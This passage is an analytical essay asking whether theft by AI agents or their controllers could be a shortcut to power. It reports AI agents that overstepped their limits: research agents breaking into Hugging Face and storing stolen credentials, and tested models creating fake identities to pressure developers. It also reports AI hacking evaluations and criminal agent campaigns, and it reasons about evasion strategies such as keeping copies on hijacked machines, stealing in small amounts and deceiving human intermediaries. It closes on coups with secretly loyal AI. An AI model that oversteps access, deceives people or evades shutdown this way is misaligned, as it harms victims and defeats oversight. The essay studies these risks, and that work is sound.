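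On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff saw no connection with Hugging Face at first. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in the stranger's account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in. Its investigators had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July.

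That was fast, but OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool sent an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, they found that someone had taken administrator control of the server that supplied the agents with software. They took the server offline and fixed several weaknesses, then resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the next day.

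#### How the discoveries compare

| Incident | What raised the alarm | What identified the AI | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Firewall alerts | Matching times in the training records | Not published |
| Test tokens | Nothing until September | The model's reasoning log | 91 days |
| Hugging Face | The break-in, then an alert at OpenAI | Matching credentials, account and server name | 7 days after the attack ended |

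The two cases that set off security alarms both involved unusual network traffic or access. The test-token case was much less noticeable and took the longest to find. AISI also noticed unusual traffic in July, when data was leaving its research systems through Tor. Tor hides where traffic is going, but a network's owner can often see that a machine is using it, which may be suspicious in itself. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* reports that models under test had taken 19 malicious actions in 10 of 122 runs, including creating fake identities to pressure software developers.

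Outsiders had less evidence to work with when they found AI agents using DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming site, as a message board. Fortune (2026) reports that a group called the Nightingale collective counted more than 15,000 edits by agents over about two months. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Those names are a useful lead, but they don't establish who ran the agents, because anyone can open an account with a name like OpenAIResearcher.

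In the ROME, test-token and Hugging Face cases, the company running the AI had the AI's logs and chose to publish what it found. A criminal would have the same logs but keep them secret. Even an honest company might hesitate to publish, and one commentator in Scientific American suggested that some companies may not have been as forthcoming as OpenAI. Hugging Face had a good chance of finding the culprit on its own because it already had the name of an OpenAI server. If the agents had been running on hijacked machines, the server name would have led to another victim instead.

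### The unequal cost of being named

North Korea is already under such heavy sanctions that one more accusation changes little, and its hackers remain out of reach. In June 2025, the United States accused four North Koreans of stealing cryptocurrency and put them on a wanted list. The foreign ministry in Pyongyang called this slander, according to TASS's *US poses cyber threats to other countries*, and the Binance theft followed sixteen months later.

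Being identified puts North Korea's helpers at more risk than North Korea itself. The Korea Herald's *North Korea leads global crypto hacks with $2b in 2025* (2025) reports that the US government identified the Cambodian group Huione in 2025 as a key launderer of North Korean money and barred American financial institutions from dealing with it. Brokers who saw that happen can demand a larger share for handling the next theft, so being named probably still costs North Korea some money.

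A company has far more to lose. It needs banks, chip suppliers, landlords, and courts that will enforce its contracts, and its employees can testify against it. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty in 2023 to a felony linked to failing to prevent money laundering on the exchange, and stepped down as chief executive. A company that had stolen billions itself could expect a harsher penalty than one that let other people launder money. Political connections can soften the penalty, though. Trump pardoned Zhao in 2025, and Zhao is still a Binance shareholder.

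A faction inside a government or company is even more vulnerable in one respect, because its colleagues could remove its members as soon as they learned of the theft. Those colleagues share its offices and computer systems, so they could investigate it much more easily than a foreign police force could.

The difference can be put as a simple condition. Let *U* be the usable take, *V* what the thief would lose if identified, and *p* the chance of being identified. On money alone, the theft pays only if

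*p* < *U* ÷ *V*.

With the middle estimate for Binance, *U* is $1.21 billion. A company with $20 billion to lose would expect to profit from the theft only if its chance of being identified were below about 6%. Even that threshold is probably too high, because an identified company would probably have to give back whatever it hadn't spent. A gang with $5 million to lose would profit even if it were certain to be identified, although prison might still deter its members.

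Companies face milder consequences for an accident than for a crime. OpenAI stayed in business after admitting that its agents had attacked another company. The model fared worse. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all work with that family of research models and locked away their weights, apart from one little-used version that it found later. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the model involved. An AI that depends on its developer's machines can lose everything when the developer identifies it, but one with copies elsewhere would lose much less, because defenders would have to remove the copies machine by machine.

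Another thief has good reason to let North Korea take the blame, because the consequences of being identified are so unequal. Hardly anyone would believe North Korea's denial, even if it were true. Copying its methods might mislead investigators for a few weeks, but the real thief would eventually need to spend the money. If the stolen coins paid for a company's servers, it would be hard to explain the theft as North Korea's.

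### Does blame come too late?

An accusation may not matter much to a thief who has already used what they stole, especially if it was computing power. The thief who ran up nearly $1 million in AI charges in eight hours would have finished before even the Binance analysts could have named anyone, and nobody can take back used processing time. The owner may recover the money through a refund or a lawsuit, but the thief keeps any program, stolen data or trained model that the work produced.

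Stolen coins take longer to use. Chainalysis found that North Korean laundering typically runs for about 45 days after a large theft, and turning the coins into cash can take months more. The FBI named North Korea two days after the Binance theft and five days after Bybit, when most of the laundering was still ahead. The first Binance freezes came within 40 minutes, because an issuer can freeze stolen coins once it knows which addresses hold them. Identifying the thief helps more later, when brokers decide whether the money is worth the risk of sanctions.

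The delay could be decisive if a controller used the stolen resources to grow. If a controller started with $1 million of stolen computing equipment and doubled it every four months, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would be worth about $3.4 million after seven months, the time investigators took to name the thief in the DMM case. That is a useful gain, but the controller would still need a landlord, an electricity supplier and a bank. After five and a half years, the time it took to make arrests in the Bitfinex case, the same growth would multiply the original $1 million more than 90,000 times. Shortages of chips and buyers would surely slow the growth long before then, and growth that fast would also attract attention.

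A controller can still lose a great deal if the accusation comes late. Police can seize chips years after someone bought them with stolen money, just as they seized the Bitfinex coins years after the theft. The prospect of seizure can also deter a company from stealing, even if it expects to enjoy the proceeds for a while. That prospect would do little to deter a controller who expected to have AI copies running on other people's machines by then, because arresting the controller wouldn't switch them off.

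## Would a much stronger AI escape these limits?

A stronger AI would escape some of these limits. It could find more flaws, move faster, imitate other attackers better and run hundreds of small thefts at once. But thieves also lose a lot after the break-in, when an issuer freezes coins, a buyer refuses them or an owner unplugs a machine, and being better at intrusion doesn't let the thief control those decisions.

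| Limit | What sets it | What greater skill would change |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a way in | Skill and computing power | A great deal |
| Speed of the theft | Skill, and any transfer limits the owner has set | A great deal, up to those limits |
| False trails | Skill at imitation | Something, until the thief spends the money |
| Running many small thefts | Labour | A great deal |
| Freezes | Coin issuers | The thief can convert coins sooner, but can't undo a freeze |
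| Finding buyers | Brokers, exchanges and chip sellers | Little, except through deception |
| Keeping hijacked machines | Owners and providers | The thief can hide longer, but can't stop a shutdown |
| Whether the ledger stands | The people who run the network | Very little |

The division isn't perfectly clean, because an AI that was good at deceiving people could influence some of their decisions too.

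### How fast intrusion skill is growing

AISI, the UK institute behind the Cooling Tower test, measures AI hacking skill by the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, where length is the estimated time a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the figure for the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which implies nearly sixfold growth in a year rather than almost threefold.

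Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the test could no longer measure the limit of its ability. The doubling times are also rough, because only those six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and for most of the tasks AISI used experts' estimates instead of timing anyone.

AISI also builds simulated company networks, called ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. The network was small and nobody was defending it.

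AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December 2026, AISI announced that two had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under those conditions is at least about three in four.

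The typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) also lists what made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections. The network had automatic defences, but no security team watched it. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had not meant to be accessible at the start.

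RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless treats the results as a lower bound and sees no sign that progress is slowing. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it is possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. He adds that the test doesn't show they could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

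Models have more room to improve on tests that use real products. The security company Irregular asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite".

### A hundred companies for $5,000

Criminals already use AI to break into companies with little effort. Reuters' *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies* describes a campaign that began on 25 September 2026. The hacker gave AI agents instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters and had them target more than 1,200 websites, mostly online shops. The agents got into over 100. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, could watch the campaign because the hacker had left the control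 software open to the internet.

Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of AI processing. That is roughly $50 per successful break-in, or $4 per site tried. The estimate leaves out the hacker's time and other equipment.

It is also unclear what the hacker got for the money. The hacker wanted lasting access to shops' payment systems, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents*, but Reuters couldn't establish how much data, if any, left the victims' systems. The appliance maker SharkNinja said its compromised site held only product support information. Fagerland saw another hacker try to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange, but Reuters doesn't report that the attempt succeeded.

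An earlier campaign did produce something to sell. El Balad's *مخترق صيني يستخدم وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي لاختراق أكثر من 100 شركة* reports that over five days in September, a hacker spent about $8,000 using AI agents to get into at least 30 websites and reach more than 600,000 credit card records. But banks can cancel cards and reverse payments. Charging every card $20 would bring in $12 million, though the thief would need a business account to collect it, and complaints from thousands of customers would all point to that account.

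Researchers disagree about how sophisticated these attacks are. Fagerland thought some of the attacks he watched were impressive. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, studied a different group that used the same software against at least 19 organisations and got into 10. It concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks but not their complexity, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026). Both could be right about their own cases. In both, one operator, or perhaps a few, did what would once have taken a large team.

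AISI's tests and these campaigns show how well an AI breaks into systems, but not how much a thief could take, how long they could keep it or what they could buy with it. If the cost of a break-in fell from $50 to nothing, a thief who made 100 break-ins would save $5,000.

### The KelpDAO theft

The theft from the staking platform KelpDAO in April 2026 shows both how other people's reactions limit a thief and how far the damage spreads. KelpDAO gave people who deposited ether a token called rsETH, which they could use on about 20 other networks. To allow this, a bridge kept rsETH locked on Ethereum and released it when a message arrived from another network. One outside verifier checked the messages.

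On 18 April, the thieves fed that verifier false information about what had happened on another network. Galaxy Research (2026) reports that the verifier's own keys were never compromised. The bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, in a single transaction. KelpDAO paused its contracts 46 minutes later and blocked two further attempts.

Selling that much rsETH would have crashed its price, so the thieves used it as collateral at Aave, the largest lending platform in DeFi, and two smaller platforms. They borrowed about $236 million in forms of ether, which have far more buyers, and had no reason to repay the loans. Aave stopped accepting rsETH 77 minutes after the theft, too late to prevent the borrowing.

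A decision Aave made in January helped the thieves. It raised the maximum that certain borrowers could take out against rsETH from 72% of the token's value to 93%. If the limit had been 72% everywhere, the thieves could have borrowed no more than about $210 million.

#### The run on Aave

Aave's depositors now faced losses because the collateral behind the thieves' loans was damaged. They knew that those who withdrew first would get all their money, while the rest might have to wait. In two days, the value held on Aave fell by $8.45 billion to $17.9 billion. The value held across DeFi fell by about $13 billion, as users also withdrew from platforms that held no rsETH.

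ForkLog's *Aave Experiences Over $16 Billion in Deposit Outflows in Days* reports a larger fall in deposits, from $45.8 billion to $29.6 billion by 23 April, probably because its figures include deposits Aave had lent out.

The withdrawals were about 29 times as large as the theft, but most of that money wasn't lost, because its owners took it elsewhere. Aave's risk adviser estimated far smaller losses, of $124 million to $230 million in loans that nobody would repay, depending on how KelpDAO divided the shortfall. By mid-May, an industry rescue fund had raised more than $300 million in ether, according to index.vn, and KelpDAO and Aave were preparing to resume rsETH operations.

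#### The freeze on Arbitrum

The thieves had turned what they borrowed into about 106,000 ether and left 30,766 of it on Arbitrum, whose Security Council later froze some of the Binance money as well. On the evening of 20 April, nine of the council's twelve members approved an emergency change to the network's software that let them send a transfer in the thieves' name without the thieves' key. The council moved the ether to a wallet that only a vote of Arbitrum's token holders can unlock, then reversed the change. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) values the ether at $71.1 million.

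That left the thieves with 75,700 ether, worth about $175 million, or 60% of what they had taken. They began moving it to new wallets immediately after the freeze. About $80 million reportedly went through THORChain in under 48 hours, according to Traders Union's *Kelp DAO faces $292M exploit and Arbitrum freezes $70M+, Momin Saqib notes*.

Some users were uneasy about the freeze because the council could use the same power to move anyone's coins. Others defended it as a rescue that did not affect anyone else's balance, according to Whale Alert's *KelpDAO’s $292M rsETH hack linked to North Korea’s Lazarus* (2026).

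A stronger AI would probably have noticed the council's power and kept all the ether on Ethereum itself, where no such council exists. That would have saved the thieves $71 million. But the AI could hardly have prevented the run on Aave, because depositors were reacting to the size of the loss.

### The DAO theft

Ethereum has no emergency council, but its users once cancelled a theft. The theft was from The DAO, an investment fund that ran on a smart contract. In the spring of 2016, its members put in about 12 million ether, then worth around $150 million. On 17 June, someone exploited a flaw in the contract and took about 3.6 million ether, which was worth roughly $50 million and made up more than 4% of all ether. Ether's price fell by about a third within two days.

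The fund's rules kept the thief from withdrawing the coins for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue. Developers wrote a software change that would move the fund's ether to a new contract, where members could reclaim it, without erasing the old transactions. An informal vote weighted by holdings was 87% in favour, although holders of only about 5% of all ether took part. On 20 July, 33 days after the theft, most of the people who ran the network adopted the change.

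A minority refused to rewrite the ledger, because they thought a ledger that people could change was no better than a bank's. They kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic, and the thief still had 3.6 million coins there. A few months later those coins traded at about a tenth of ether's price.

The rewriting was possible partly because the coins had not been moved. After the Bybit theft in 2025, some well-known investors asked for another rewrite, but Ethereum developers said it would be unworkable. The thieves had already begun trading the coins, so cancelling the theft would also have cancelled payments to people who had nothing to do with it. An AI that spread its coins quickly would have the same protection. But the Bybit thieves had taken less than half a percent of all ether, and users might accept much more disruption to undo a theft twenty times as large.

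### Selling a tenth of all ether

An AI that stole a tenth of all ether, about 12 million coins, would still have to sell them. At the price of roughly $2,311 per coin implied by the Arbitrum freeze, they would be worth $27.7 billion.

What a large seller gets depends on market depth, the value of the buy orders waiting close to the current price. As a generous round figure, suppose that the world's exchanges together have $200 million of orders within 2% of the price. Suppose also that each further 1% fall attracts as much new buying, in dollars, as the last. Let *V* be the value of the coins at the starting price, and *K* the depth, $200 million ÷ 0.02 = $10 billion. Then

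final price = starting price ÷ (1 + *V*/*K*)

proceeds = *K* × ln(1 + *V*/*K*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With *V* at $27.7 billion, the thief gets about $13.3 billion, and the price ends up at 27% of where it started.

That assumes nobody else reacts. In the second case below, frightened holders sell two coins for every one the thief sells. In the third, 90% of the buyers also withdraw their orders.

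| | Thief's proceeds | Share of starting value | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else reacts | $13.3 billion | 48% | 27% of the start |
| Other holders sell 24 million coins as well | $7.4 billion | 27% | 11% of the start |
| The same, and most buyers withdraw | $1.5 billion | 5% | 1% of the start |

Selling the coins costs the thief $14.4 billion, and loss of confidence could cost up to $11.8 billion more. Even $1.5 billion is a lot of money, but to get it the thief would need exchanges to accept coins from what would be the most famous theft in the world, and to pay out for them.

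A thief who sold slowly would do better. BitMine, an American company, bought about 4 million ether in the second half of 2025, which shows that the market can handle that much in six months. At that pace, selling 12 million would take about a year and a half. But other holders would know the sales were coming and might sell first, and Ethereum's users would have far longer to reverse the theft than the 33 days they needed in 2016.

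The value of the stolen ether would also depend on how the AI got it. Stealing keys from a few careless companies would leave the rest of the ether as sound as before. But if the AI had found a way to forge anyone's signature, buyers would have reason to doubt every coin on the network, including those they had just bought, so a thief would gain most from this method by using it rarely.

### Could a cleverer plan avoid these losses?

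#### Taking only coins that nobody can freeze

A thief could avoid stablecoins and take bitcoin and ether instead. Companies froze hardly any of either after the Binance theft. The thief would still face falling prices, brokers' fees and months of delay, but these are minor problems for a moderate sum. Judging by the Bybit case, a controller who needed a few hundred million dollars and could wait half a year could probably get it this way, if they could find brokers as willing as North Korea's. Market depth becomes a serious problem only for thefts many times larger.

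#### Stealing slowly

An AI could also keep every theft too small to attract much attention, so issuers would not hurry to freeze the funds and market prices would not fall. A thousand thefts a year of $219,000 each, the median in TRM's data, would bring in $219 million.

But a clue left in one theft might link it to the others, and investigators could then combine what they knew about all of them. If each theft had a 1% chance of leaving such a clue, the chance of leaving none would be 37% after 100 thefts (0.99¹⁰⁰) and under 1% after 500. A thousand extra thefts would also more than triple the yearly number that TRM records.

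This answer isn't very strong. Linking a series of thefts doesn't necessarily identify the thief, and an AI could use different methods and brokers for different thefts. With so many criminals now using AI agents, a rise in small thefts wouldn't point to any one of them. A slow thief gives up the quick start that made theft attractive, although $219 million a year would still be more than most honest businesses earn early on.

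#### Striking many targets at once

The Binance freezes came within 40 minutes because several companies could concentrate on one theft. An AI that robbed fifty exchanges in the same 20 minutes would give the same people fifty times as many addresses to check.

Exchanges and platforms wouldn't have to check every theft before acting. Exchanges can stop withdrawals, and platforms can pause their bridges, as several did after the KelpDAO theft even though they had no rsETH. A general halt would trap much of the thief's money along with everyone else's. Fifty thefts at once would also frighten holders more than a single theft would, so whatever the thief kept might be worth far less.

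A halt also blocks legitimate transactions, though, and someone has to be available and willing to order it. The Binance thieves converted some of their stablecoins before the freezes, and fifty teams of AI copies might convert more.

The case that a much stronger AI would still face these limits is weakest for computing power, which doesn't lose value when people panic. The largest known spree on a single victim's account ran up nearly $1 million in AI charges in under eight hours. A hundred such sprees at once would be worth $100 million at list prices. If those prices reflected the computing used, that would take about 4.5 million H100s for eight hours, more than a quarter of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. At the steep discount seen in some AI subscriptions, it would still take about 180,000. Providers don't have that many idle, so the AI would run out of spare capacity before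 it ran out of victims. But it might get much of that spare capacity and use it before providers realized the incidents were connected.

#### Using human intermediaries

An AI could pay people to handle whatever it can't do itself, such as selling coins, signing leases or receiving chips. North Korea's brokers show that plenty of people will do this for a share, though any of them might cheat the AI or inform on it.

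But people who don't know whom they work for can't reveal much. An AI could pose as an ordinary foreign client and hire accountants and lawyers who believed they were working for a real company. The thieves who robbed Drift spent months building relationships with people there, and an AI could maintain hundreds of such relationships at once. Deception could remove limits that seem to depend on other people's decisions.

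Deception would work better on some people than on others. A broker who wants the business may avoid asking questions, but Tether's staff can freeze coins that Binance has reported stolen without trusting the thief or even hearing from it. Any issuer, exchange or tracing company with the power to act could cost the thief part of the money, so it would have to deceive or outpace all of them to keep everything.

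### Defenders with the same AI

Owners can use AI to find flaws in their own systems. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and other organisations that maintain critical software early access to Claude Mythos Preview, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic added another 150 organisations in 15 countries in June 2026, according to Csernatoni and Pawlak.

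That head start seems to be getting shorter. AISI found that the best freely downloadable models performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The NCSC expects downloadable models to match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability during 2027. But AISI's comparison used models from before the latest jump in ability, so the gap could widen again. Criminals also don't always have to wait for downloadable models. The hacker who broke into more than 100 companies appears to have used Anthropic's Claude Code as well as a Chinese model.

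#### Patching

Finding a flaw helps a system's owner only after somebody fixes it. Suppose attackers need 20 days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, and a company needs 30 days to install the fix, so it is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 1 day and the company's to 5, the company is exposed for only 4 days. If the company's time falls only to 20 days, because staff still have to test every update and wait for a quiet weekend, its exposure grows to 19 days. The NCSC now tells organisations to deal with flaws within hours.

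Large banks and cloud providers may manage that, but a small waterworks probably can't, and some smart contracts can't be changed at all once they are on the blockchain. Neglected systems will therefore get more dangerous to own even if the best-defended ones get safer, because thieves can target the neglected ones. Many of these have little worth stealing, though the computers that approve payments for large exchanges are an exception.

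#### Who gains when both sides improve?

Suppose a system has *n* flaws. The defender finds and fixes each with probability *d*, and the attacker finds each with probability *a*. If their searches are independent, the chance that the attacker finds at least one that the defender missed is

1 − (1 − *a* × (1 − *d*))ⁿ.

With 20 flaws:

| Attacker finds | Defender fixes | Chance of a way in |
|---|---|---|
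| 10% | 50% | 64% |
| 90% | 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 99% | 18% |

Both sides get much better between the first row and the second, and the attacker gains. When both improve again in the third row, the defender gains because hardly any flaws remain. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described this general pattern in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019).

Nobody knows which row best describes today's software, and companies keep adding flaws by writing new code. The searches also won't be independent if attackers and defenders use the same model, because they will tend to find the same flaws. That favours whoever searches first, so even a few months of early access is valuable. But early access helps defenders only against software flaws, and an attacker can still trick an employee.

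Defenders can also rely less on being more skilled than the attacker. If an exchange held large withdrawals for 24 hours, its staff would have a day to notice a theft, however quickly the AI had broken in. Customers would dislike the wait. An intruder who controlled the system enforcing the delay could also switch the delay off, so that system would have to run on separate equipment that couldn't be reached from the exchange's own network.

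## When would theft beat earning, and for whom?

The value of a theft depends on what the thief already has and how quickly they could get more without stealing. A billion stolen dollars would transform the prospects of a controller with a few rented machines, but would hardly matter to the head of a company that earns more than that every month.

### The shortcut argument

The case for theft as a shortcut to power rests on five premises:

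1. The actor lacks the money or computing power that its plan requires.
2. Theft would supply them sooner than trade, taxes or investors could.
3. The actor can hold what it steals for long enough to use it.
4. The stolen resources would give the actor more power.
5. Being identified would not cost the actor more than the theft brings in.

If any of these five conditions is false, the theft may still make someone rich, but it does little to help them gain power. All five must also hold for the same actor, and the actors who most need stolen money can often do the least with it.

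| Actor | Lacks resources? | Is theft faster? | Can hold what it steals? | Can turn it into power? | Can afford exposure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of a leading AI company | No | No | Not once a court gets involved | Yes | No |
| Head of state | Rarely | No, taxes bring in more | Yes, at home | Yes | Often |
| Outside group with a copied or open model | Yes | Probably | Small sums | Some computing power, little else | Only if it stays small or hidden |
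| Sanctioned state | Yes | Often | Yes, except for frozen coins | Yes, mainly into weapons | Yes |
| AI acting on its own | Yes | Probably | Briefly, on any one machine | Only with human help | Only if it has copies elsewhere |

### Theft against the biggest budgets

TRM valued the Binance theft of October 2026 at $6.36 billion. The thieves can spend $1.21 billion of that within a year, in the middle estimate. Anthropic's stated revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, $9 billion at the end of that year and over $47 billion in May 2026. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres.

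| | Yearly amount | Time to match the gross take | Time to match the usable take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, start of 2025 | about $1 billion | over 6 years | 15 months |
| Anthropic's revenue, end of 2025 | $9 billion | 8 months | 7 weeks |
| Anthropic's revenue, May 2026 | over $47 billion | 7 weeks | 9 days |
| Capital spending by the four firms, 2026 | about $725 billion | 3 days | 15 hours |

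This comparison overstates the company's advantage because it uses revenue rather than profit. Anthropic has to pay for staff and computing power, while a thief has few expenses. But even if Anthropic kept only a tenth of its revenue, at May's rate it would match the thieves' usable take in about three months, and nobody would try to seize the money.

A company that had fallen behind would have more reason to steal. For a business the size of Anthropic at the start of 2025, $1.21 billion was more than a year's revenue. But the company could still lose its whole business if it were caught.

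### What a billion dollars would rent

At October's price of $2.74 an hour, renting one H100 for a year costs about $24,000. With $1 billion to spend, a thief could rent

$1,000,000,000 ÷ ($2.74 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 41,700 GPUs

for a year, or about 32,300 at the median advertised price of $3.53. If each copy of a strong AI needed eight GPUs, 41,700 would run about 5,200 copies. They would work 168 hours a week instead of 40, so they would put in the hours of about 22,000 full-time staff. That is a huge workforce for a small group, although the GPUs would amount to only 3% of the projected capacity of Colossus 2.

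In the middle estimate, the Binance thieves can use 19% of what they took. At that rate, to have $1 billion to spend, a thief would have to steal about $5.3 billion, and only the Binance thieves have ever taken that much at once.

The thief would then have to find the machines. On-demand H100s were sold out in March 2026, so nobody could open an account and start 41,700 of them. A customer who wants that many normally signs a contract in advance and may have to pay a deposit. The seller will want to know who owns the customer, whether it can pay for the whole term and whether American export rules allow the deal. The customer's bank will ask where the money came from. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

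Offering more money wouldn't produce more machines quickly. 41,700 H100s need roughly 60 megawatts of electricity, including cooling. A provider without spare power would have to arrange a supply before installing them.

Splitting the order would make the checks easier to pass. A hundred companies could each rent 417 GPUs for $10 million a year, a fairly ordinary order. But the thief would need a hundred sets of directors, bank accounts and plausible businesses, and investigators who exposed one company might find the others through a shared address or accountant. Scattered GPUs also wouldn't suit a large training run.

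### Smaller ambitions

Many plans cost much less than competing with an AI company. The figures below are approximate, especially the one for North Korea, which doesn't publish a credible military budget. The US State Department has estimated that budget at around $4 billion a year.

| Need | Rough cost | What $1.21 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|
| A British party's general election campaign, at the legal limit | £34 million ($45 million) | 27 campaigns |
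| Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign | $1 billion | 1.2 campaigns |
| Russian state pay for the Wagner mercenary group, year to May 2023 | $1 billion | 14 months |
| North Korea's military budget | $4 billion a year | Between 3 and 4 months |

Stolen money could pay for any of these, at least in part. Whether it would bring power is less certain.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, tried to buy political influence with money he took from his customers. American prosecutors said he spent more than $100 million of it on donations before the 2022 elections, some of them in other people's names. He got access to politicians, but FTX went bankrupt three days after the vote, and a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Campaign donations have to be made under a name that can appear in public, so a thief has to find people willing to lend their names.

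Wagner had about 50,000 fighters in Ukraine at its peak. In June 2023, its leader turned part of this force against Russia's military leadership, took over an army headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow. He called off the mutiny within a day. The regular army hadn't joined it, and more money might not have changed that.

North Korea can turn money into power more easily because it already has an army, weapons laboratories and a government that nobody at home can challenge. In 2023, a White House official estimated that cyber theft had paid for about half of its missile programme. This is the best real example of theft working as a shortcut. But the thefts strengthened a state that already existed, and after nearly a decade of stealing, North Korea is still poor and isolated.

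### People who already hold office

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is the most detailed account of how a small group might use AI to seize a country, and stolen money plays no part in it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They think the people most likely to attempt a coup with such systems are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

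The argument is that even a dictator today depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order or carry it out slowly. If AI systems replace them, a great deal of power passes to whoever decides which orders the systems obey. A head of state can press for military robots that follow presidential commands. The head of an AI company can tell its systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to one person, and that generation can do the same to its successors. Either might also keep the most capable systems away from everyone else.

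All of this depends on having an insider's position, which a thief can't easily buy. The insiders would also have far more computing power. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system with human ability, assuming each copy used computing power as efficiently as a brain. Even one million copies would be about 200 times the 5,200 that $1 billion would run in the rental example.

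#### What hacking would add

The report describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. A single leader might control the systems through a badly designed chain of command, or a developer might have made them secretly loyal. Someone might also secretly build a new robot army or hack the weapons the state already has.

The hacking route requires an attacker who is much better at intrusion than everyone else and can break into many autonomous weapons at once, disabling some and taking over others. Forethought points out that even hundreds of different systems could share the same flaws if one AI project designed most of them, which would make such an attack more plausible. It also says that current military systems are too few and not autonomous enough for this to work.

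An attacker has two advantages in hijacking an army rather than a waterworks. Staff can walk up to a pump and run it by hand, but they can't safely do that with an armed robot. The attacker may also need control for only a day or two. Davidson is less sure military systems would be easy to subvert. In AXRP's *46*, a podcast episode on the report, he says a military would have many specialised systems that interact in complicated ways, and contractors who might notice something wrong with the designs.

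Coups can also succeed with very few people. Forethought cites Dahomey, now Benin, where 60 troops deposed the president in 1967, and Ghana, where 10 soldiers carried out the 1981 coup. In the AXRP interview, Davidson draws on a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh to explain how so few can win. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so most will side with whoever they expect to win. The plotters therefore seize a radio station, announce that they have already succeeded, and rely on nobody contradicting them. Soldiers are much more likely to believe that announcement from a general than from an outsider, even one with a billion dollars in bitcoin.

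Money matters more for building a robot army in secret. In the report's example, an AI company raises trillions of dollars from customers and investors and spends it on factories. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive orders the factories to make drones. The company gets all its money lawfully and commits a crime only at the end. A head of state who wanted a private force could misuse the defence budget, a kind of theft that requires no hacking.

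#### Presidents and chief executives

Davidson thinks a president can gather power openly, with a legal reason for each step, whereas a company would have to hide any secret loyalties it put into its systems, even though it has exclusive access to them from the start. Somebody might expose those loyalties five years later by trying a newly discovered test on a stored copy of the model. He thinks countries that are already autocratic, such as Russia and China, are at greatest risk, because their leaders have fewer obstacles left to remove. For the United States, he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% but called the number "very made up", so it is best read as a sign that he takes the danger seriously.

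A president or the head of a leading AI company has little reason to steal money, but might have other uses for intrusion. Forethought suggests that a leading AI project could sabotage its rivals' training runs, or even make their models secretly loyal to itself. A company could gain far more by setting its rivals back six months than by stealing $6 billion. Such attacks would be more likely if the government approved or nobody could trace them.

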